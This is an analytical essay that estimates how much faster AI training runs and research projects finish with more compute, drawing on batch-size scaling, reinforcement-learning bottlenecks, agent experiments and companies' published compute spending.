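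Careful engineering can bring training closer to perfect scaling. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes tests of Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 32 to 4,096 chips. At 4,096 chips, training ran at about 80% of the speed that perfect scaling would give. Measured from 32 chips, that would be an exponent of about 0.95. The team reached this only after adjusting the network, the communication software and the model code.

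The delay before any data arrives sets a further, harder limit than the amount of data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even the smallest multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. In their simplified model with 100 blocks of layers, one step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Once a step is that short, extra chips don't help and the exponent is zero. Current runs are far from this limit, because typical multiplications take between 1 and 10 milliseconds.

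They calculated how these limits would affect a run that had to finish in three months. With NVIDIA's H100 chips, efficiency starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, and a run of more than about 2 × 10^31 is impossible. A run of 2 × 10^28 operations was about 200 times the largest at the time, and would keep at least 2.5 million H100s busy for the full three months. Much faster links across the whole cluster would raise the point where efficiency starts to fall to 4 × 10^29.

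A company that wants to finish a run sooner reaches these limits with a smaller run. In their formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time allowed. The limit falls from 2 × 10^28 to about 2 × 10^27 if the company has one month instead of three, and to 2 × 10^26 if it has nine days. They expected the largest runs to grow 4.2-fold a year. If that has continued since late 2024, the largest runs are now near 2 × 10^27, and a company could in theory cut their length from three months to one before the network slowed them much.

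That is probably optimistic. The researchers expect real runs to do worse, because their analysis ignores chip failures and assumes that work divides evenly. Another model, in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), is far less favourable and predicts that a 1.8-trillion-parameter model's training speed on current systems peaks at 16,384 chips and then falls. The essayist Gwern guesses in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* that the gains run out at around a million chips.

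The estimates differ so much partly because they depend on the network and the batch size. The Epoch AI analysis assumed that the critical batch size grows with compute to the power 0.17. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a power of about 0.23, which would move the limits further away. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a power of 0.33, which would raise the point where efficiency falls to 3 × 10^33, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic.

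Training could instead become highly serial, for example if a new method learns best from one carefully chosen example at a time. Gwern puts the chance of this at under 25%. In that case, a run might only be able to use a few dozen or a hundred chips, and adding more would slow it down.

### Small experiments have more room

An experiment that runs on eight chips usually does so because the team has no more to spare, not because the work can't be divided further. Eight chips can process a large batch in several rounds before each update to the model. With more chips, the team can keep the same batch size and number of updates, and do fewer rounds per update.

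Hugging Face's standard SmolLM3 test, which took a day and a half on eight chips, could realistically have run in an hour and a half on all 192 of the team's test chips. For the test's 45 billion tokens, the formula from Zhang and colleagues allows a batch of about 2.3 million tokens, which means about 19,500 steps. At the original test's speed per chip, a step would take 6.6 seconds on eight chips and 0.28 seconds on 192. At the H100 network speed in the Epoch AI analysis, machines would need about 0.01 seconds per step to exchange gradients. Even if they did nothing else during the exchange, the test would take only about 4% longer than with perfect scaling. This estimate leaves out start-up time and faults.

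Results from other small runs are also encouraging. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes runs on 10.4 billion tokens in which the best loss changed by no more than 0.004 as the batch grew eightfold, from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. In *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026), going from 4 to 16 chips gave 99% of a perfect fourfold speedup, cutting one pass through the data from about 21 hours to a little over five, and left the final loss essentially unchanged.

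Sutskever's enthusiasm for running one experiment quickly on a big cluster therefore makes sense for tests of this size, but less so for a run that already occupies most of the cluster.

### Reinforcement learning has to wait for the longest answer

Developers also train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a set of problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts. A language model writes each attempt one token at a time, because every token depends on those before it. More chips can produce more attempts at once, but they do little to speed up any single attempt.

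Writing the attempts takes up most of the time in each training step. *RollPacker* (2025) found that it took about 70% across three kinds of task, and *SRT* (2026), which used a small model, found an average of 65% across four algorithms. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) gives a range of 64% to 82%, rising with the maximum length of the answers.

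A few very long answers cause much of the delay. In the RollPacker tests, three quarters of answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had 16,000. In *APRIL* (2025), more than half ended within a few thousand tokens, while some came close to the limit of 32,768. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of that length would take 11 minutes, and most of the chips would spend much of that time waiting. In one test, each chip went from doing 13.71 trillion operations a second to 0.11 trillion as the last answers finished.

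*BatchGen* (2026) tested using the idle chips to help write those last answers. With 16 chips and 256 answers, the final few answers took between 30% and 80% of the writing time. Spreading each remaining answer over several chips, and using less precise arithmetic, cut the total writing time by only 5% to 10%. This is good evidence that concentrating compute on a single answer helps little.

Writing takes 60% to 80% of training time in the BatchGen figures. If extra chips can't shorten the wait for the last answers but speed up everything else perfectly, we can roughly estimate that 18% to 64% of the run is serial. Ten times the chips would then make the run 1.5 to 3.8 times faster, which corresponds to exponents of about 0.2 to 0.6.

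The exponent could be higher if the team also used the extra chips to collect more answers before each update and needed fewer updates as a result. McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to tolerate especially large batches because results on those tasks are very noisy. Developers can also update the model without waiting for the slowest answers, but the model then learns partly from answers that an older version wrote. According to *Seer* (2025), many practitioners still prefer to wait because training is more reliable that way.

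Longer tasks lengthen the wait. Suppose a model learns to do programming jobs that take six hours per attempt, including time spent waiting for software to build and tests to run. If the training needs 100 updates, one after another, it takes at least 25 days, and more AI chips wouldn't make the tests run faster.

### The compute exponent of one run

For large runs on text, the exponent depends on how large the batch already is relative to B_crit. Bergsma and colleagues found that the batch sizes DeepSeek recommends generally lie between the most efficient batch and B_crit. Enlarging the batch tenfold makes a run 5.5 times faster if it starts at a tenth of B_crit (an exponent of 0.74), but only 1.8 times faster if it starts at B_crit (an exponent of 0.26). The developer may do better by splitting the same batch across more chips, if the network still allows it.

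The ranges below are rough estimates for a tenfold increase in chips. The estimate for frontier runs is the least certain because the leading companies publish little about them.

| Kind of run | Compute exponent *a* | Speedup from ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment, up to a few hundred chips | 0.9 to 1 | 8 to 10 |
| Frontier run on text | 0.3 to 0.8 | 2 to 6 |
| Reinforcement learning with long answers, same batch | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.6 to 4 |

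A second tenfold increase would help less in every row, and it might not help at all for a frontier run that had already reached both its critical batch size and the limits of its network.

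## How much faster does a whole research project finish with more compute?

Faster training runs shorten only the part of a project spent running them. The rest of the time, people or AI agents are thinking of ideas, writing code, waiting for chips to become free, reading results and deciding what to try next.

### Where a project's time goes

Take the ten-week project from the earlier examples, with four weeks of serial work and six weeks that depend on compute. Suppose it consists of small tests with a compute exponent of 0.9, and that its time divides up like this:

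| Step | Weeks now | Weeks with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of an idea and planning a test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing and debugging code | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Waiting for chips | 1 | 0 |
| Running experiments | 5 | 0.6 |
| Analysing results | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Deciding what to try next | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 4.6 |

Each test runs eight times as fast, but the project goes only 2.2 times as fast. Running experiments now takes 14% of the project's time, so a second tenfold increase in compute would save only about half a week. If the project consisted of one large run with an exponent of 0.5, running it would still take 1.6 weeks, and the project would go 1.8 times as fast.

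Extra compute doesn't directly speed up the thinking, coding and analysis. It can even make them take longer if people use it to run more experiments, since someone has to code those experiments and analyze the results.

Real projects divide their time very differently. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) timed three AI agents that ran experiments and wrote papers about them. Experiments took 67% to 83% of the total time. If experiments sped up in proportion to compute, then by Amdahl's law ten times the compute would make these agents 2.5 to 4 times faster, and unlimited compute three to six times faster. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the time recorded for experiments seems to include time the agents spent fixing them. Claude Code, one of the three agents, took more than 40 hours on some runs because it kept reworking its experiments.

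Some projects hardly depend on compute. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records between them (METR, 2026). They had spent an average of about 24 hours on each of the six records METR asked about. Most of their time went on ideas that failed, and carrying out a good idea could take as little as ten minutes.

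Each of them had spent $3,000 to $4,000 in total on chips for all their records. METR assumes an hour of their work is worth $150. If the other records took as much work as those six, the labour for all 25 was worth about $90,000. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. Ten times the chips would probably have made little difference to these two people, so their compute exponent was close to zero.

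Projects at large AI companies probably fall in between. Most of Forethought's interviewees saw running time as the main obstacle, but one said talent limits fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) more than compute does.

### Running experiments before the last result is in

If a team has more chips than one experiment can use, it can also save time by starting the next experiments before the current one finishes, covering each result the current one might give. Most of these experiments will turn out to be unnecessary, but the one the team needs will already be done.

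Suppose each experiment either works or fails, and the team would want to run a different experiment next in each case. Three steps of the project then look like this:

- Experiment 1
  - If it works, experiment 2
    - If that works, experiment 4
    - If that fails, experiment 5
  - If it fails, experiment 3
    - If that works, experiment 6
    - If that fails, experiment 7

A team that runs one experiment at a time might do 1, 3 and 6. A team in a hurry can run all seven at once and have the same three results after one round, with four experiments wasted. Covering *d* steps in advance takes

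1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(*d* − 1) = 2^*d* − 1

experiments, when only *d* of them matter.

| Steps covered at once | Experiments run | Experiments needed | Share wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 7 | 94% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 99% |

With ten times the compute, the team can cover three steps and run three of the eight possible experiments for the fourth. If each experiment's two possible results are equally likely, the team advances 3.4 steps per round on average. Twenty times the compute gives 4.3 steps, 100 times gives 6.6 and 1,000 times gives about ten. Each doubling adds roughly one step, so the exponent falls as compute grows, from about 0.5 at ten times to 0.33 at 1,000 times.

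The team can do better if it can guess the results. If one result has a 90% chance at every step, the best plan is to run only the experiments on the expected path through the tree. Ten times the compute then gives an average of 6.5 steps per round and 20 times gives 8.8, but the average on that path can't exceed ten however much compute the team uses. A team that can predict nine results out of ten also has less reason to run the experiments.

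Speculation also requires people to write more experiments, seven instead of three in the three-step example. If coding time already limits a project, this extra work could cancel the gain. AI agents can do the extra coding much faster, so speculation may suit them better than it suits people.

Small tests are usually worth speeding up individually before trying any of this, because spreading one over ten times as many chips makes it eight to ten times faster and wastes very little compute. But ten times the chips might make a reinforcement learning run only 1.6 to 4 times faster, so running several possible next experiments at once could be as good or better.

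Running experiments at the same time wastes nothing if a team needs every result regardless of the others, as it might when testing six model sizes. But improvements to a model can interact, so testing each one separately may not show their combined effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several improvements one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that training would become 21.7 times as efficient as with an older design, but the measured combined gain was 7.9 times.

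A team can find such interactions in a single round by testing every combination. With five changes that can each be on or off, that takes 32 experiments, compared with five if the team adds one change at a time. Testing every combination uses more than six times the compute, but it is still a good use of chips that would otherwise sit idle.

### What different exponents would mean

The table below gives the speedup for a project that receives ten or 20 times its usual compute. The fourth column shows how a company's throughput would change if it switched from running ten such projects at once to running them one after another, with all its research compute on each in turn.

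| Compute exponent *a* | Speedup with 10 times the compute | Speedup with 20 times the compute | Throughput, compared with ten at once | A project that might be near this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 18% | People spend most of the time thinking, coding and reading results |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 32% | Runs take most of the time, but each result decides the next experiment |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 56% | Small tests, with software doing most of the work between them |
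| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100% | A long queue of independent tests |

If the exponent is 0.25, doubling the compute from 10 to 20 times the usual amount raises the speedup only from 1.8x to 2.1x. If the exponent is 0.75, the speedup rises from 5.6x to 9.5x. A company deciding whether to concentrate its compute therefore needs at least a rough idea of the exponent.

Several things push a project towards the top of the table:

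- People have to do a lot of thinking, coding or reading between experiments.
- The next experiment depends on the result of the last, and the result is hard to guess.
- The project needs data from the physical world. One of the Forethought interviewees gave robotics as an example of a field that suffers badly from this.
- The run is already so large that more chips barely speed it up.
- The team is short of ideas.

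Long experiments raise the exponent if more chips shorten them, and lower it if they don't. For example, extra compute would shorten a two-day test on eight chips far more than a two-day reinforcement learning run.

A project moves towards the bottom of the table when it has many independent tests, a score that a program can calculate, and code that an AI agent can write and check. A project that would otherwise wait a long time for chips also gains by skipping the queue, but it gains this way only once, and other projects then have to wait.

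Human work between experiments lowers the exponent, however long the runs are. A project whose experiments take days but need only an hour of human attention each is therefore a good candidate for extra compute, as long as its runs can use more chips.

### What forecasters have guessed

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much faster a single project would go if it had a whole company's compute. The closest estimates are of the progress of a whole company or programme.

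The forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines two AI companies that use the same total amount of compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 staff, none of them better than the typical employee of a leading AI company today, and 500 million chips, but only a week. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match SlowCorp's week of progress.

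A tenth of a year is about five weeks, so SlowCorp, with 50 times the chips, would progress at most five times as fast as NormalCorp. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4. SlowCorp's smaller and weaker staff lower the figure, so an equally well-staffed company should do better. But the comparison leaves out any difficulty SlowCorp might have in spreading its work over so many chips, which is a large part of the problem for a real company.

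One commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher but couldn't do a normal large training run, because those take longer than a week. The same commenter thought SlowCorp would do much better in a world where AI development had always worked under these limits, because large runs would be far more parallel and finish in a day, and companies would have invested more in automating tests. Another said that ten times the chips generally won't make a training run ten times faster, because moving data would limit its speed. A third noted that chips sit idle while people decide what to run, so SlowCorp would waste a seventh of its compute if it spent one day of its week deciding.

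Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would go five times as fast with ten times the compute, which implies a higher exponent of about 0.7, but a programme can spread its chips over many projects. Neither guess is based on a measurement, and the exponent for a single project could be much lower even if both guesses are right.

### Experiments with AI agents

AI agents can now run machine-learning experiments by themselves, so it should be possible to time the same agent with different numbers of chips. Several recent experiments come close to this.

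SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave the coding agent Claude Code 16 chips and a program called autoresearch. The agent tried to improve a small language model by changing its training code and running five-minute tests. In eight hours it submitted about 910 experiments and reduced the model's error score from 1.003 to 0.974. According to Claw Times, the agent reached its best result nine times faster than a simulated agent with one chip.

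Taken at face value, that speedup implies an exponent of about 0.8. But one chip could finish at most 96 five-minute tests in eight hours, so the agent ran at least nine times as many tests, and the speedup may simply reflect that. A real agent with one chip would have seen each result before choosing the next test, so it might have needed far fewer than 910 tests. SkyPilot also promotes using more machines, and it reported only one run.

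The extra chips changed how the agent searched. With one chip, it would try a change, check the result and try another. With 16, it ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments at a time, which could reveal interactions between settings. In one round, it tried six model widths and could see at once which was best.

METR's agents had even more chips and gained much less. METR gave each of six AI models 32 H100s and up to $10,000 to spend over five days on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the time by about 1.5% and 1%, which METR considers equivalent to one or two human contributions. METR estimates that a person needs about 16 hours of work for each 1%.

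Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training code, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Human contributors mostly work on a single chip. These agents probably would not have found much more with 320 chips.

METR offers one comparison. In earlier runs, each agent had only eight chips. With 32 chips and new tools for running experiments in parallel, agents waited less and spent money on model use about twice as fast. If their progress sped up as much as their spending, the exponent would be 0.5. But METR changed the tools as well as the number of chips, and it describes the observation as anecdotal.

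*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built at Meta that ran about eight times as many experiments on eight chips as on one. Older agents waited while each experiment ran, and on demanding tasks could test only 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day. AIRA2 gives each chip its own agent, which starts a new experiment as soon as it finishes the last. On 30 machine-learning competitions, it ranked above about 81.5% of entrants on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours.

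Running eight times as many experiments doesn't mean the system reaches a good answer eight times sooner. Three times as many hours of work added only 1.6 percentage points, although each point is harder to gain near the top of a ranking. Every chip also comes with its own agent, so adding chips adds researchers, and any improvement could come from either.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that better chips made no clear difference to the quality of papers written by AI agents. The researchers repeated eight research tasks three times each on eight H100s instead of the slower A6000s they had used before. The papers' average score fell by 0.24 points, and the researchers concluded that compute was not the main limit. The test measured the papers' quality, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have reached the same quality sooner on the faster chips.

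Agents also waste a lot of their compute. In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight AI models worked on tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. Only 52% of the chip time went to work needed for the answer. In one run the chips were busy 93% of the time, but the agent still took 19 hours to reach the right answer. Better supporting software removed more than 80% of the extra time for five of the models. *ComputeWise* also cites one study in which agents scored lower when reminded to use their hardware, and another in which agents got worse results with a tool for running jobs in parallel.

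Apart from any gain in speed, parallel work may produce ideas that a single agent would miss, because several agents look in different places. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared a single agent with three teams of agents that worked at the same time on a model's architecture, training schedule and optimiser. It measured progress by the number of experiments, not elapsed time, so the teams couldn't win just by having more chips. The teams' first improvement was one that the single agent never proposed in 100 attempts.

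None of these experiments isolates the effect of compute on the time a project takes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) includes 6,840 agent runs on past NanoGPT records, but it varies models, search methods and hints rather than compute. METR notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents do better than people with small budgets and worse with large ones, but "budget" there means time or money in general, not compute specifically.

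Trammell proposes giving growing numbers of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun and measuring their progress over a fixed period. That would show how well research divides among more researchers. To measure the compute exponent, an experimenter would instead have to keep the agents the same, give them one, ten and 100 times the chips, and time how long they took to reach the same result. This experiment would be fairly cheap on a problem as small as NanoGPT, but the exponent might be different for a project with large training runs.

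### Buying time with people or money

Managers in other fields have long tried to finish projects sooner by spending more. In 1975, the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop and teach the new people, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. The number of pairs of people who may need to coordinate rises from 45 in a team of 10 to 4,950 in a team of 100.

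Lawrence Putnam, who studied large software projects in the 1970s, proposed that the total work in a project rises with the fourth power of how much its schedule is shortened. Finishing in half the time takes 16 times as much work, and the team needs 32 times as many people because it has only half as long to do it. Speed therefore rises with staff to the power of 0.2, so ten times the staff would make a project only 1.6 times faster. The rule is rough and can't be expected to hold for a tenfold increase in staff.

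The SlowCorp post uses 0.4 as the penalty for adding workers. That is about the harshest penalty its author has heard of, and he believes it comes from studies of software engineering. At 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as making the existing ones five times faster.

Nelson's fighter aircraft example is more encouraging. If the air force built four prototypes at once instead of up to three one after another, it would spend money 1.8 times as fast and finish 1.5 times as fast, which is an exponent of about 0.7. Finishing sooner costs little here because the prototypes are cheap and the air force can test them side by side. Once it had built enough prototypes, spending more would save almost no time.

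All of these figures describe people or money, so they are only loosely relevant to compute. Adding chips doesn't require training new people or holding more meetings, which are two of the main reasons large software teams slow down. But extra chips don't let a step start before the one it depends on has finished, and somebody still has to think of experiments worth running.

### Using the compute for larger experiments

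A team with ten times the chips may prefer to run larger experiments rather than finish sooner, because some methods work well only at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type. To perform as well as a Transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gave about 77 times. A small test would have shown that the Transformer was better, but not how much its advantage would grow with more compute.

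The largest Transformer in these tests had only 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2017 is an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues warn that this estimate is sensitive to how well LSTMs improve with scale and that better settings might narrow the gap.

Most of the other improvements they tested helped about as much at every size they tried. They compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and the gap hardly changed with scale. A company can therefore test many ideas on small models without being misled. But they estimate that two changes that became more valuable with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data.

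The worst case is a method that looks harmful in a small test. Suppose a new method is 0.8 times as efficient as the old one on a small model, but its relative efficiency rises by 50% with every tenfold increase in compute. With ten times the compute it would be 1.2 times as efficient, and with 100 times the compute, 1.8 times. A team with only enough compute for the small test would drop it. Gundlach and colleagues say that such methods may exist, and that limits on compute could therefore prevent researchers from discovering improvements as well as from using them.

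One Forethought interviewee gave a possible example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. If so, thousands of quick experiments on the older models might have taught researchers very little about the technique.

The necessary size of a test is uncertain. A commenter on the SlowCorp post guessed that developers usually test new training methods with at least a hundredth of the compute of the final run, but added that he had never worked at a leading AI company. If the final run would use all of a company's research chips for 90 days, a test with a hundredth of that compute would take nine days on a tenth of the chips. With all the chips, it would take less than a day if scaling were perfect, or about two days with an exponent of 0.7. If the commenter is right, concentrating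 compute could save weeks on a project that needs several such tests in a row.

A company could also plan a smaller final run, so that realistic tests need less compute. The SlowCorp post suggests that a company with automated researchers might make its final run about 1,000 times smaller in exchange for many more tests near full scale. It estimates that the company would lose the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

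Evidence from past improvements may overstate how much large experiments matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have found such methods because their compute kept growing. If they had expected to have the same number of chips for years, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at the scale they already had. If they had found enough of those methods, a company today would lose less by running only small, fast tests.

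## How do AI companies divide their compute, and what does the division show?

A final training run uses more chips than almost any experiment, but final runs make up a small part of companies' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data (training material that a model generates).

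The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Final runs took about 8% of the total if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, and about 12% if it didn't spread the cost at all.

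The cost of the final runs is harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's final run, probably the most expensive, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the lowest figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the highest gives almost $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

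Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of training each company's released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
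| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them.

All these percentages are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people debug code or wait between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

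Hugging Face's final run for SmolLM3 took 63% of the chip time, a far larger share than at any of these companies. But Hugging Face counted only the tests for that one model, and it could build on methods that others had published. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need less exploration because they, too, can build on others' methods. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

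A run that accounts for a small share of the year's spending can use a large share of the chips while it lasts. Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* that OpenAI rented about 250,000 H100s on average in 2024. On that estimate, the GPT-4.5 run would have occupied between 16% and 40% of them for several months, and a larger share of the chips used for research. OpenAI does concentrate compute, but only part of it and only for one stage of the work.

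More recent figures mostly show how companies divide compute between research and customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion of it on training, research and internal use of Claude, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but doesn't disclose how the company decides who gets it.

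### Who decides

OpenAI's executives have been more open about this. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said on the Core Memory podcast in December 2025 that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects every month or two. The ranking helps them divide up compute. Greg Brockman, the president, said a few months earlier that senior management sets the split between research and products. He described allocating chips as "pain and suffering" because so many of the proposals are good.

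If 300 projects shared the research compute equally, each would have a third of one percent, and giving one project all of it would multiply that project's compute by 300. The ranking presumably makes the shares very unequal, so a project near the top of the list would see a much smaller multiple.

OpenAI has also postponed some projects to concentrate on others. On 1 December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He delayed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse so that the company could focus on improving ChatGPT. Ten days later OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2. Models take months to develop, though, and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. Altman also encouraged people to move between teams, so it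 would be hard to separate the effect of extra chips from the effect of extra staff.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, and mentioned growing demand for compute. The video researchers stayed and began working on simulating the physical world for robotics. Some of the freed chips had been used to make videos for users, so the closure didn't just move compute from one research project to another.

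SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, has instead begun renting some of its compute to Anthropic and Google, even though it had the least of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. This suggests that the extra chips would not have greatly accelerated its own most important project. But SpaceXAI may have accepted slower progress in exchange for the money, since Anthropic's contract is worth up to $120.5 billion, which could buy many chips later.

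These episodes show that companies can move large amounts of compute when they want to. They don't show how much faster the favoured projects went, because nobody has published a comparison with how long those projects would have taken without the extra compute.

### Would one at a time be faster?

Perhaps we can learn something from the fact that companies so rarely go all the way. Suppose a company has ten equally valuable projects, and each takes ten weeks on a tenth of the research compute. If it runs them all at once, they all finish in week ten. If it runs them one after another with all the compute, each takes 10/10^*a* weeks, where *a* is the compute exponent. The first project waits for one such period, the second for two, and so on up to ten, so

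average finish = 5.5 × 10/10^*a* weeks

With perfect scaling, no project is delayed and the average project finishes after 5.5 weeks, 0.55 times as long as in parallel. With an exponent of 0.5, the average project finishes after 17.4 weeks, 1.74 times as long as in parallel. The two plans give the same average when the exponent *a* is about 0.74.

The exponent below which a company should run its projects all at once, rather than one at a time, depends on how many projects it has. The threshold is 0.58 with two projects, 0.78 with 20 and 0.88 with 300. A company with 300 equal projects could have an exponent of 0.85 and still be right to run them all at once, so the fact that companies run many projects at once doesn't show that the exponent is below 0.74.

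The calculation also assumes that no new projects arrive. With an exponent of 0.74, the company would need 18 weeks to finish all ten projects one by one. If ten new ones arrived every ten weeks, its backlog would keep growing, however good the average for the first batch. Research companies have a steady supply of new ideas, so throughput matters to them, and working on one project at a time makes sense only with an exponent closer to 1.

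### Uneven shares

A company can also run everything at once but give some projects more compute than others. Berg, Vesilo and Harchol-Balter (2020), in *heSRPT*, worked out the best way to do this for computer jobs whose speed grows as a power of the number of processors, which is the same formula as the compute exponent. Number the *m* unfinished projects from the one with the most work left to the one with the least. To minimise the average finishing time, project *i* should get this share of the compute:

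share = (*i*/*m*)^(1/(1 − *a*)) − ((*i* − 1)/*m*)^(1/(1 − *a*))

When a project finishes, the company recalculates each remaining project's share of compute. If several projects have the same amount of work left, the company can number them in any order.

With two equal projects and an exponent of 0.5, the formula gives one project 75% of the compute and the other 25%. In this example, each project would take ten weeks on half the compute.

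| Plan | First project finishes | Second project finishes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% each | Week 10.0 | Week 10.0 | 10.0 |
| One after the other | Week 7.1 | Week 14.1 | 10.6 |
| 75% and 25% | Week 8.2 | Week 11.2 | 9.7 |

The first few chips speed up a project the most, so leaving the second project with none is wasteful. Giving the first project extra chips is still worthwhile, because it finishes sooner and the second project can then use all the chips.

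The same thing happens with ten equal projects:

| Compute exponent *a* | Average finish, all at once (weeks) | Average finish, one at a time (weeks) | Average finish, best shares (weeks) | Leading project's initial share under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 30.9 | 9.9 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 17.4 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 34% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 100% |

At an exponent of 0.5, the best plan brings the average finish forward by only half a week. The first project finishes in a little over seven weeks, but the last takes nearly 13. An equal split is therefore a reasonable choice for a manager who doesn't know the exponent. It adds almost nothing to the average wait if the exponent is 0.5 or less, whereas running projects one at a time could triple it.

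The best shares also depend on how much each project matters. If delaying one project by a week does ten times as much harm as delaying any of the other nine, then with an exponent of 0.5 that project should get 78% of the compute. It would go 2.8 times as fast as it would with a tenth of it.

This makes it very hard to infer the exponent from a company's compute shares alone. A company that gives its main project about 34% of its compute might have an exponent of 0.75 and think all ten projects equally valuable, or it might have an exponent of 0.25 and think the main project a little over three times as valuable as each of the others.

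Research also violates several assumptions in *heSRPT*. The formula requires every project to have the same exponent and a known amount of work left, but researchers often don't know whether a project needs another week or another year.

### Other reasons to run many projects

Companies might spread their compute across projects even if one project could use all of it well. The most obvious reason is that a project given all the compute may fail, but that uncertainty alone doesn't rule out trying approaches one at a time.

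Companies also divide their compute because their products have separate deadlines. Between early 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI released or announced GPT-4o, the reasoning models o1 and o3, the video model Sora Turbo and GPT-4.5. Customers wanted different things from these, and finishing one early would not have made up for releasing another a year late. MiniMax shows the same pattern. Its Hailuo video products brought in about a third of its 2025 revenue, and Hailuo 02 alone took roughly 40% of the compute for its final runs, by Denain and Wu's estimate. I expect any company with several profitable products to divide its compute somewhat like this, whatever the exponent.

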